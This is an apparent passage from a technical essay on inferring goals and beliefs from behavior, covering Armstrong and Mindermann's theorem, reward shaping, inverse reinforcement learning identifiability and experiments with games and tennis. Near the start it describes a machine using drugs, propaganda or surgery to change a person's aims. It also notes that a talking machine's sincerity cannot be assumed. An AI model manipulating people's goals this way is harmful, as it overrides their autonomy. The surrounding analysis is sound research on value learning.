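| to make exactly the turns in the table | best action | 0 |
| to make any turns except those in the table | worst action | 4 |

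All five explanations predict the same four turns, but they imply conflicting ways to help the robot. When the parcel is on the left in dim light, a helper who accepts the first explanation would steer the robot left. A helper who accepts the fourth would leave it alone, and one who accepts the fifth would reverse every turn it makes.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which a machine uses drugs, propaganda or surgery to make a person pursue a new aim. The person's behavior fits at least two explanations. The first is that the person is rational throughout and wants the new aim once altered. The second is that their goal never changed, and the machine has broken the link between that goal and their actions. We would normally choose the second, but a machine that gave the first even a small probability might have reason to impose an aim that is very easy to satisfy.

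### Why simplicity does not decide

Three of the five explanations look like cheating, because they copy the robot's behavior into the rule or the goal. Scientists usually exclude such explanations using Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann use a standard mathematical version based on *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in some chosen programming language. The corresponding prior gives an explanation of complexity n a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight.

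We can build three trivial pairs from any policy π:

- *No reward*: R is zero everywhere, and D always returns π.
- *Greedy maximizer*: R gives 1 to the action that π takes in each situation and 0 to all others, and D picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- *Greedy minimizer*: R gives −1 to the action that π takes and 0 to all others, and D picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

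The proof that these pairs are nearly as simple as possible takes two steps. First, any compatible pair encodes the policy, because we can recover π by applying D to R. If the instruction to do this takes a bits, then

K(π) ≤ K(D, R) + a

Second, a short piece of code can turn any program for π into any of the trivial pairs. If this code takes at most b bits, then

K(trivial pair) ≤ K(π) + b

Combining the two gives K(trivial pair) ≤ K(D, R) + a + b for every compatible pair, including the simplest one. Neither a nor b depends on the policy, so even if a person's policy takes billions of bits to describe, the trivial pairs are within the same small constant of the shortest explanation.

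A similar argument applies to opposite goals. The negative of a decision rule D, written −D, does for each reward function what D would do for the opposite one, so (−D)(R) = D(−R). If D and R fit the policy π, then −D and −R also fit it, because (−D)(−R) = D(R) = π. The negated pair's description is only two minus signs longer, so favoring simpler explanations does little to distinguish a robot that wants parcels from one that wants to avoid them but is bad at avoiding them.

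These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which the operations used in the proof take little code. We could design a language that encodes the explanation we favor as the single digit 0 and makes all others very long, but this would only hide our preference for that explanation in the choice of language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider changing the measure of simplicity:

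- Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the no-reward pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy maximizer looks slower, because it seems to need a run of the policy for each action it compares. But a rule that can read the reward function's source code can recognize the policy inside it and run it once.
- Limiting the complexity of the goal alone favors the no-reward pair, whose goal is as simple as possible. Limiting the complexity of the decision rule alone favors the greedy pairs.
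- Requiring the goal and the rule to be about equally complex excludes all three trivial pairs, but an explanation could use the no-reward pair in some situations and the greedy maximizer in the rest.

### Is the intended explanation more complex?

The proof shows that the trivial pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the *intended* pair, the explanation we would endorse, is more complex than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and they argue for this informally because a formal definition of a reasonable explanation would probably solve the whole problem.

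Part of their argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person's decision rule has to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The trivial pairs contain no such detail. The no-reward and greedy maximizer pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the greedy minimizer pair implies that every action is a mistake.

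They also argue that the policy doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An intended pair therefore seems to include information about whoever is judging. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of deriving goals from behavior, without success.

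Critics reply that an explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest one available. Perhaps the shortest description of the robot's policy is "go to the parcel, but turn right in dim light". The no-reward pair would then have to contain this description, as in "want nothing, and do what a parcel-seeker that turns right in dim light would do", so it would be slightly longer. This possibility is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove.

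Armstrong has answered that the intended pair of rule and goal determines both the agent's policy and a complete record of its mistakes, so it must contain at least enough information for both. This is true, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether the shortest program for the policy already works by applying the intended rule to the intended goal. If it does, the record of mistakes requires almost no extra information.

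If the critics are right, the size of the constant in the proof matters. Suppose that wrapping the intended pair inside a trivial one adds 20 bits to the description. The prior then favors the intended pair by 2²⁰ (about a million) to 1, which would be good enough for most purposes. But if negating both the rule and the goal adds only 5 bits, the odds against the opposite goal are just 32 to 1. No later evidence can improve these odds, because the two explanations predict the same behavior. Using a different programming language could reverse them.

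The critics add that the same reasoning would undermine physics. We could explain the history of the universe by ordinary laws acting on an initial state, or by an empty initial state and a "law" that lists every event. Physicists don't worry about the second explanation. However, they can often ignore the choice between theories that agree on every prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if a rival to general relativity makes identical predictions, we can use either theory to make them. The choice between two goals that predict the same behavior still matters, because a machine that serves one may do things the other forbids. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar contrast between predicting people, which is the purpose of Dennett's intentional stance, and finding out what they want in order to satisfy it.

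The critics have shown that the conjecture needs a better argument. Their own hypothesis is most plausible for a machine, such as a chess program, that computes its actions from an explicit goal. It is less plausible for people, because the shortest description of human behavior may not divide into a goal and a decision rule.

### The same proof for beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann treat false beliefs as part of the decision rule, and they don't state a theorem about beliefs. Their proof extends easily, though. Let the decision rule take a belief Q as well as a reward function R, so that an explanation fits if

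D(Q, R) = π

The rule that returns π whatever it receives now fits every belief combined with every reward function.

A functionalist could fairly object to the constant rule that a state with no influence on behavior isn't a belief. But a rule that responds to beliefs can still fit the behavior with the wrong belief. Suppose a perfectly rational rule D gives the policy π for belief Q and reward R. For any other belief Q′ and reward R′, let D′ be the same as D, except that the outputs for (Q, R) and (Q′, R′) are swapped. Then D′(Q′, R′) = π, and D′ is rational for every combination of belief and reward except at most two.

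Such a rule is contrived, and specifying its exceptions may take many bits. A systematic change can take far fewer. Suppose a robot wants a parcel and believes it is on the right, but its steering system flips its map left to right. The robot turns left, just as a rational robot would if it wanted the parcel and believed it was on the left. The first robot's rule adds one instruction to the rational rule, to flip the map, so simplicity favors the rational explanation only by the length of that instruction.

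When we assumed that Mr. Smith was rational, we could conclude from his bets only that he considers certain events possible. Without an assumption about his decision rule, we can't conclude even that, because his bets are compatible with his being certain that those events won't happen. However, the theorem is only about which explanations fit, and an observer may have good reasons to find some of them more plausible than others.

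### Preferring goals that the agent is good at

One such reason is competence. We say that a chess program wants to win because winning is a simple goal that the program is very good at achieving. Levine treats agency as a matter of degree, from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human, and asks what increases along this scale. If we could measure that quantity, we might attribute to an agent the goal that gives it the highest score.

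Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into a calculation. They compare two ways to describe a system. A *device* description says directly which output follows each input. An *agent* description gives a goal and says that the system usually takes the best action for it. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

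Here M_agent is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all agent descriptions, and M_device is the same average over the device descriptions. Both averages weight each description by a prior, which can favor short descriptions.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent descriptions allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions made each move depend on the previous move and on what was in front of the triangle.

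- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description won by more than 200 million to one.
- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description won by about 940 to one.
- When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the agent description still won by almost 100,000 to one. The balloon was hard to reach, so getting there at all was good evidence of a goal.
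- When it headed for one balloon and then for another, the result depended on the hypotheses. Agent descriptions that allowed a change of goal easily beat the device, which in turn easily beat agent descriptions with a fixed goal.

In the experiment, this method avoids trivial goals because "make exactly these moves" isn't one of the four goals it includes. In the general version, the difficulty with constants returns. If the device descriptions include all computer programs, one of them is an interpreter that takes a goal and works out the best actions. A device description is then longer than the agent description by at most the length of this interpreter. Penalizing devices for computing time weakens this limit, but the method may then always favor agents, because their planning time isn't penalized. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a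 goal. Because the answer depends so much on such choices by the observer, they present their definition of agency as relative to an observer.

The calculation also does less to exclude opposite goals than the experiment suggests, because it treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand. Suppose our robot reaches a fork ten times and turns toward a visible parcel every time. If it wants the parcel, its error rate is probably near 0, and the average probability of this behavior over all error rates is 1/11. If it wants to avoid the parcel, its error rate is probably near 100%, and the average is again 1/11, so the behavior supports both goals equally. This tie doesn't arise on the grid, where an agent that always errs can go in any of three wrong directions, so each particular move is less probable. To break the tie at a fork, the observer has to assume in advance that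 low error rates are more likely than high ones.

AI safety researchers have discussed a stricter test in online forums, partly in response to Armstrong and Mindermann. It asks how much harder it is to achieve a goal than to state it. In simplified form, the score for a belief Q and a goal R is

g = C(policy) − C(Q) − C(R)

C(policy) is the lowest complexity of any policy that does at least as well as the agent, judged by Q and R. C(Q) and C(R) measure how complex the belief and the goal are to specify. One version of this measure counts computing time and memory as well as program length. This matters because "try every possible continuation and pick the best move" is a short program for perfect chess, but it would take far too long to run.

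For example, suppose it takes 2,000 units to state the rules of chess and the goal of winning, and at least 50,000 to play as well as a certain program. Winning then scores 48,000. The goal of making exactly the moves that this program makes would take about 50,000 units to state, so it scores about zero. The goal of losing also scores badly, because playing worse takes few units. The test therefore excludes all the trivial pairs and the negated one by assuming that the agent is competent. This is a quantitative version of Davidson's requirement of coherence.

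Yet the test fails to separate beliefs from goals. The robot that turns toward every parcel it sees may want parcels, or it may want to avoid them and believe that its camera swaps left and right. The same policies do well on both interpretations, so C(policy) is the same. The two goals are about equally complex to state, and so are the two sets of beliefs, unless the prior strongly disfavors swapped cameras. The test has a similar problem with the commuter's umbrella. Both explanations of her choice give every action the same expected utility, so their scores can differ only in how complex her probabilities and losses are to state. The discussion of the test includes a conjecture that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and goals, but the conjecture's proposer came to think that its formal statement was false and that a different version might work.

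### Why people agree about each other

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. These assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations, and people can't have learned them from observed behavior alone.

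That seems right, and it explains why the intended explanation feels simple to us. We apply these assumptions without effort, just as we recognize faces without being able to write down how. But agreement is weak evidence that the assumptions are true, since people could share a mistake. A better reason to trust them is that other people have brains and needs like ours. This reason doesn't apply to an unfamiliar machine, even if everyone who watches it reaches the same verdict.

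People's statements about their goals and mistakes don't resolve the ambiguity by themselves, because the policy in the theorem covers everything a person does, including what they say. Someone who says "I'd be exercising now if I were more rational" seems to rule out the explanations that they want nothing or that they never err. But the no-reward pair predicts that sentence as accurately as it predicts the evening on the sofa. To treat the sentence as evidence about the goal, we have to assume that the speaker is sincere and knows what they want.

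Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer an agent's goal. Some researchers try to learn the agent's biases along with its goal, starting from a nearly rational decision rule, and others look for evidence inside the agent. Someone trying to elicit latent knowledge from a machine that can talk can't assume that it is sincere, though that assumption would be convenient.

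## Which assumptions let researchers estimate beliefs and goals together?

Behavior alone is compatible with every goal, yet economists and machine learning researchers routinely estimate what people want from what they do. They manage this by assuming, before they look at any data, that the agent's beliefs, goal or decision rule takes a certain form. Rawat and Rust compare two fields that do this: inverse reinforcement learning, and structural econometrics, which estimates preferences in order to predict responses to new policies. Both are trying to solve the same equation:

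π = f(β, r, p)

Here π is the policy (the probability of each action in each state), β is the discount factor, r is the reward function, p is the agent's world model, and f is the decision rule. The researchers start with π and must infer β, r and p from it.

### Counting the unknowns

For an agent with |S| states and |A| actions, Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns. An observer can measure only |S|(|A| − 1) independent choice probabilities. With three states and two actions, there are 22 unknowns and 3 measurable probabilities.

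The count needs two corrections. The probabilities of the three states an action might lead to must add up to 1, so the third follows from the other two. The agent's beliefs therefore contain 12 free numbers instead of 18, and the total falls to 16. (For ten states and three actions, it falls from 321 to 291.) The formula also counts the reward for only one of the two actions in each state, which amounts to assuming the other reward is known. Without that assumption, there are three more unknowns, or 19 in all. Rawat and Rust describe the situation as "more equations than unknowns", but by their own count there are more unknowns than equations.

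Of the 19 unknowns, 12 are beliefs, six are rewards and one is the discount factor. Even an observer who knew the beliefs and the discount factor would have to infer six rewards from three measurements.

### Different rewards for the same behavior

Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to construct rewards that an observer can't tell apart. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each state. An agent with the reward r_h below has the same policy as an agent with the reward r:

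r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The agent gains h(s′), discounted by one step, when it moves to state s′, and loses h(s′) when it acts there. Over a whole trajectory, these terms all cancel except h for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Ng and colleagues called this *potential-based reward shaping*.

To see it in numbers, we need a decision rule. Both fields commonly assume *softmax* choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

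π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. With two actions, the log odds of choosing the first equal the difference between their Q values, divided by σ. We can set σ to 1.

Suppose the robot at the fork knows the parcel is down the left branch and values a reward half as much if it comes one step later (β = 0.5). It turns left 88% of the time. Here are two explanations.

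| | It wants the parcel | It likes turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for turning left | 0 | 2 |
| Reward at the parcel | 4 | 0 |
| Q for turning left | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 |
| Q for turning right | 0 | 0 |
| Left turns, parcel on the left | 88% | 88% |
| Left turns, parcel on the right | 12% | 88% |

Setting h to 4 at the parcel and 0 everywhere else turns the first explanation into the second. While the parcel stays on the left, the robot's behavior cannot distinguish the two explanations. If the parcel moves to the right and the robot knows it, the robot will usually follow the parcel under one explanation and keep turning left under the other.

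The two explanations predict different behavior when the parcel moves because the second attaches its reward to the turn. If it instead assigned 2 points to any turn that leads to the parcel, the reward would move with the parcel, and both explanations would predict the same behavior wherever it was.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows the full extent of this ambiguity for softmax agents. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function gives the agent both those values and the observed policy. With three states, three values can be chosen freely, which accounts for the difference between the six rewards and the three measurements.

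One remedy is to assume that rewards depend only on the state the agent is in, and not on what it does there, which rules out preferences such as a taste for turning left. Justin Fu and colleagues built a method on this assumption in 2018. Rawat and Rust describe a test of it in which the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. The robot failed completely with the reward learned by an earlier method, which depended on how the original body moved, but it learned to crawl with the reward from the new method. The method's guarantee holds only if each action has a single possible outcome in a given state and the reward really depends only on the state.

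Another remedy is an *anchor action*, whose reward the observer claims to know in every state. In a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that quitting the story has a reward of zero and measured the rewards for reading on relative to that. That seems reasonable for readers, but a model with a wrong anchor will still fit perfectly, so the error can go unnoticed. At the fork, a robot that has reached the parcel has only one thing left to do, so an anchor there fixes the parcel's reward by assumption, and an observer who sets it to zero will conclude that the robot likes turning left.

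### Assuming that beliefs are accurate

*Rational expectations*, the assumption that the agent's beliefs about transitions match the actual probabilities, removes the most unknowns. An observer can then estimate p by recording what happens after each action. In the example with three states, this determines all 12 beliefs. The assumption is a statistical counterpart of Davidson's requirement of correspondence, but it is stricter because it allows no false beliefs about how the world works.

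If researchers assume rational expectations when an agent's beliefs are wrong, they will mistake its errors for part of its goal. Suppose a driver can take a side road, which always takes 35 minutes, or a highway, which takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed. She always takes the highway, even though it is jammed on half of all days and so takes 40 minutes on average. Under rational expectations, this implies that driving on the highway is worth at least five extra minutes to her. But if she thinks jams happen on only 10% of days, she expects the highway to take 24 minutes and may just want to get to work quickly, in which case a traffic report would change her route.

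"Model-free" methods estimate rewards directly from records of states, actions and next states, without specifying what the agent believes. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations, since they use what happened in place of what the agent expected.

The assumption is more plausible for a driver who has compared both roads for years than for someone in a new situation. It also can't help us find out what the agent believes, because it takes those beliefs as given.

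### Assuming how the agent errs

Softmax choice is a looser version of Davidson's other requirement, coherence. It allows the agent to act against its own goal, but makes actions less likely the worse they serve that goal. A robot that turns toward the parcel 88% of the time therefore can't both know where the parcel is and want to avoid it.

The observer can also learn more under this rule than under perfect rationality. If a robot always picks the best action, its turns show that it likes the parcel at least as much as the empty branch, but not how much more. As Cao and colleagues note, a constant reward would fit too, since every action is then equally good. With softmax, the frequency of each turn measures how strong the preference is. If turning left has no reward of its own, a frequency of 88% means that the parcel is worth 4, and 73% means that it is worth 2. But the frequency depends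 only on the ratio of reward to noise, so a parcel worth 8 to a robot with σ = 2 would produce the same 88%.

Economists and machine learning researchers disagree about why the robot turns right the other 12% of the time. Economists assume that it always picks the best action, but that its choice depends partly on passing influences the observer can't see. Machine learning researchers usually assume either that the robot values some randomness for its own sake or that it makes mistakes. All three explanations give the same probabilities at the fork, so the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the robot. It matters to someone who wants to correct the robot's mistakes, because the robot makes mistakes only under the third explanation.

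### Changing the environment

When the parcel moves, the observer gets a second equation. Let L be the reward for turning left instead of right, and P the reward at the parcel. Then:

L + 0.5P = log-odds of a left turn when the parcel is on the left

L − 0.5P = log-odds of a left turn when the parcel is on the right

If the robot turns left 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second, the right-hand sides are 2 and −2, so L = 0 and P = 4. If it turns left 88% of the time in both cases, L = 2 and P = 0.

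Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider an agent that has the same rewards in two environments but different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the two cases differ enough in how actions affect the future, the agent's two policies together determine its reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect its behavior.

The environments have to differ quite a lot for this to work in practice. Suppose that in the second environment the parcel is still on the left 90% of the time, and the robot knows this but can't see where the parcel is on any given day. A robot with L = 0 and P = 4 will turn left 83% of the time. If the observer records 85%, the equations give P = 2.65 and L = 0.67, so an error of two percentage points lowers the estimate of the parcel's value by a third. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour on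 the same problem, which shows that merely having different environments isn't enough when data are limited, because the size of the error depends on how different they are.

The theorem also assumes that the agent understands both environments. If the parcel moves and the robot doesn't know, it will keep turning left, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it likes turning left. The robot that wants to avoid parcels but whose camera swaps left and right is harder to rule out. The equations for that robot give L = 0 and P = −4, which fits the data as well as P = 4. A second environment can therefore separate wanting the parcel from liking the left turn, but it can't separate a goal from the opposite goal combined with a false belief that offsets it everywhere.

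### Practice tasks with known rewards

Researchers can also learn an agent's beliefs from tasks where they already know its goal, then use those beliefs to infer its goals in other tasks. Reddy, Dragan and Levine tried this on people in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They assumed that people choose nearly optimally according to their own idea of how the world works, even if that idea is wrong.

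One practice task isn't enough to identify a player's beliefs. If the player only ever tries to reach one target, we can explain everything they do by saying they believe every action leads straight to it. Practice tasks with different targets rule out this explanation, because the same beliefs must explain the player's actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also limited the possible beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce. In simulations, adding practice tasks made the estimated beliefs more accurate. Limiting the possible beliefs also improved accuracy when the simulated player's beliefs were close to the truth.

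In the main experiment, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. The researchers searched for the game physics, including engine power and game speed, that would make each player's actions closest to optimal. The best-fitting physics was slower than the real game's, which matched the players' tendency to crash, as if they underestimated gravity.

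Reddy and colleagues checked the estimate by using it to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the software calculated where that would have taken the craft under the player's estimated beliefs about the physics, and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their actions per minute rose from 18 to 84, and the craft's average speed fell by 30%.

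This is good evidence that the estimated model is useful, but weaker evidence that it describes what the players believed, because nobody could compare it with their actual beliefs. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly might have looked like someone playing a slower game, and would also have benefited from a slower craft. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort.

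They also tested what happens without the practice tasks. In a simulated grid world, a method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Their algorithm can in principle work with unknown rewards, but they found that not knowing the rewards usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses known rewards but doesn't model the agent. It trains a neural network to predict the reward from behavior, using many examples of behavior paired with the correct reward. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching toward the goal. The network learned from 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each. The researchers then trained new robots on the inferred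 rewards and scored them on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. These robots averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the demonstrations scored zero or less.

The method also worked for simpler tasks in which the demonstrator reached for a systematically wrong place, as long as the error was consistent enough to undo. In effect, the labeled examples replace the assumed decision rule, but the method still assumes that new behavior comes from the same kind of demonstrator as the training examples. A network trained on demonstrators who always reach for the mirror image of their goal would presumably infer the mirror image of an ordinary demonstrator's goal. To use the method on an unfamiliar machine, we would need many similar machines whose goals we already knew.

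### Prior probabilities for goals and beliefs

Cognitive scientists have taken a softer approach, in which the observer starts with a probability for each possible goal and belief. Chris Baker and colleagues developed an influential version in 2017, known as *Bayesian theory of mind*, which treats an agent as planning sensibly on the basis of beliefs that may be false. In simplified form:

P(g, b | actions) ∝ P(g) · P(b) · Π_t P(a_t | b_t, g)

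- P(g) and P(b) are the prior probabilities of the goal g and the agent's initial belief b.
- b_t is what the belief b has become by step t, given what the agent has seen since.
- P(a_t | b_t, g) is the probability of the action at step t, usually from a softmax rule.
- Π_t multiplies these probabilities over all the steps.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) tested a successor to this model in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*. They showed people animations of a player in a maze trying to reach one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys might be inside boxes. The viewers didn't know which gem the player wanted or where the player thought the keys were. One group of participants wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and another group rated how likely the sentences were to be true.

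In one animation, the player walks away from box 1 and looks in box 3 at step 9. The box is empty, so the player goes past box 2 and up to box 1 at step 15. The model infers that the player first thought the key must be in box 3, and now thinks it is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2. The order of the actions helps here because a player who simply liked box 3 would have had no reason to move on after finding it empty.

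To compare the model with the ratings, Ying and colleagues had to set how confident a player must be for a sentence to count as true. The thresholds that best fit people's ratings were 20% for "might", 75% for "believes" and 95% for "must". The model's judgments correlated highly with people's. Simplified versions of the model and two multimodal language models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, did not explain the ratings.

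The experiment shows that people judge beliefs roughly as this model does, but not that such judgments would be right about an unfamiliar agent. The model allows only four goals, each a gem the player might want, and excludes the goal of avoiding a gem. This restriction is reasonable for a game because the viewers know what the player is supposed to do.

As with the preference for simple explanations, watching the agent can't change the odds between two explanations that predict the same behavior. Suppose we think there is a 90% chance that a robot wants parcels and, independently, a 99% chance that its camera works properly. Then the robot is (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.01) = 891 times as likely to want parcels and see correctly as it is to avoid parcels and see left and right swapped, however many parcels it turns toward. We can rely on this ratio if the 90% and the 99% come from experience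 with similar robots, but not if we made them up.

### When the assumed decision rule is wrong

Every method so far except supervised learning requires the observer to know roughly how the agent chooses. Some errors about this do little harm. If we think σ is 2 when it is really 1, we will estimate that the parcel is worth 8 instead of 4, but we will still know that the robot wants it.

Other errors can reverse the goal we infer. Suppose a locked door blocks the left branch on half of all days, and we don't know about the door. The robot wants the parcel on the left, so it turns left 88% of the time when the door is open and never when it is locked. Overall, we see it turn left 44% of the time. The log-odds of turning left are −0.24, and if we assume softmax choice between two open branches, we estimate that the parcel is worth −0.48 to the robot. We wrongly conclude that the robot mildly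 dislikes parcels, and more data of the same kind will make us more confident.

In the door example, the observer misjudges which options the agent has. Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that such mistakes can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference (cited in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Observers can also be wrong about how people treat time and risk. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioral research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, which can make their preferences change as a reward gets closer.

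Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate decision rule is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. For three standard rules, perfect optimality and two kinds of noisy choice, they derive exact conditions for how far an agent may depart from the rule before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate. They think no rule for human behavior will ever be completely accurate, so it matters a great deal how much error a method tolerates.

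Earlier results were mostly discouraging. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong decision rule almost always produces a wrong reward function. One standard model of noisy choice leads to the right optimal behavior only if the agent takes the best action most often. The robot with the locked door seems not to meet this condition, because it usually turns right at what looks to us like an open fork. Hong and colleagues found in 2023 that when actions vary continuously, as with a steering angle, arbitrarily small errors in the rule can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward.

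A milder form of this sensitivity appears even with two actions. A robot that turns away from the parcel once in 1,000 trials seems to value it at 13.8, and one that does so once in 100,000 trials seems to value it at 23, though their behavior differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If a loose wheel causes these rare turns, neither number measures how much the robot values the parcel.

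Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong rule can cause large errors, but that making the rule more accurate reduces them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the rule from data and ran into serious practical difficulties. The supervised method of Schwarzer and colleagues now scores close to the maximum on Shah's grid-world benchmark for every type of flawed agent tested, after training on 5,000 policies paired with their correct rewards.

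Models with imperfect assumptions have also made correct predictions. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, from 2006 and 2026, in which researchers estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. They also cite work showing that some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. Suppose we offer the robot at the fork an extra reward of 1 for turning right while the parcel stays on the left. Whether the robot wants the parcel or likes turning left, the advantage of turning left falls from 2 to 1, so under either explanation it will now turn left 73% of the time. The robot with swapped eyes that avoids parcels would do the same. An economist may therefore predict the effect of a tax correctly without having found the right goal or the right beliefs.

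## Can beliefs be recovered from behavior when the goal is known?

Professional tennis is a good place to test whether knowing an agent's goal is enough to infer its beliefs, because we can be fairly confident about what the server wants. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) tried this with elite players such as Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic.

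### Beliefs about serves

A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the receiver's right or at the body. Anderson and colleagues took these choices from an online play-by-play database. They assumed that the server's goal is to win the service game, a series of points served by the same player. They wanted to know how likely the server thinks it is, for each direction, that the serve will land in and that the server will then win the rally. Both probabilities may depend on the score and on where the player's last few serves went.

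One estimate of these probabilities used only what happened after each serve. The other also used the player's choices, by finding probabilities that would make his mix of serves the best way to win. Someone who wants to win but keeps varying his serves must think that each direction gives him about the same chance, or he would stick to the best one. The model also allows for passing influences on his choice, but their estimated effect was small.

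The results of the serves, however, showed that some directions worked better than others for most pairs of players. Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to about 92% by always choosing the best direction, as long as Djokovic didn't notice and adapt. Anderson and colleagues attribute such shortfalls mainly to mistaken beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, rather than to an inability to choose well given those beliefs.

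However, the beliefs they infer depend on what they assume the server is trying to win. They tried three goals: winning the service game, winning the current point, and winning with the current serve, which ignores the second attempt allowed after a miss. Here is what each goal implies about Nadal's beliefs when he serves to Federer.

| Basis of the estimate | Nadal's chance of winning a service game |
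|---|---|
| Games he actually won | 79% |
| His beliefs, if he wants to win the game | 64% |
| His beliefs, if he wants to win the point | 81% |
| His beliefs, if he wants to win with this serve | 81% |

Based on the same serves, Nadal appears pessimistic under the first goal and realistic under the other two. Across ten server-receiver pairs, winning the point fit the data best in four, winning with the current serve in three, and winning the game in one. In the other two, a purely statistical description fit better than any goal. Even if a narrower goal fits his serves best, Nadal probably still cares about winning the game. He may play one point at a time because planning further ahead is hard and seldom helps, in which case the narrower goal is really part of his decision rule.

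Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses data from the same project but treats the goal as unknown instead of the beliefs. He studies how much risk players take with their serves. A hard serve wins more points outright but misses more often, while a safe one leads to more rallies. Dupuy assumes that players know these chances and choose perfectly, but that they may value a point won in a rally more than one won by an unreturned serve. On this assumption, 119 of 151 players put extra value on rallies, and the effect is statistically significant for 76 of them. Without this preference, the share of service points they win would be about 0.4 percentage points higher, which would add about $33,000 to a player's expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

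The two studies concern different decisions, so both could be right. But each attributes departures from the best way to win to whichever factor it left free to vary. A player who serves too cautiously may enjoy rallies, or he may underestimate his chance of landing a harder serve. Dupuy favors the enjoyment explanation, noting that players often talk about enjoyment and that top players spend about 90% of their training time on rallies. The training time is weak evidence, because rallies may need the most practice.

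### Finding where an agent switches

An experimenter who controls the agent's situation can get more precise answers than someone watching matches. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. The experimenter gradually varies a probability until the agent switches from one action to another. Both actions must be equally good at that point, and the proof uses this equality to recover the model.

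Suppose a medical AI system has to choose between an antiviral, which can cure only viral infections, and an antibiotic, which can cure only bacterial ones. We tell it the probability q that a patient's infection is viral rather than bacterial. As we raise q from 0 to 1, the system prescribes the antibiotic until q reaches 0.4, and the antiviral after that. At the switch, the two drugs must have the same expected value:

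0.4 · e_V · v_V = 0.6 · e_B · v_B

- e_V is the probability, according to the system, that the antiviral cures a viral infection, and e_B is the same for the antibiotic and a bacterial infection.
- v_V and v_B are the values that the system places on curing each kind of infection.

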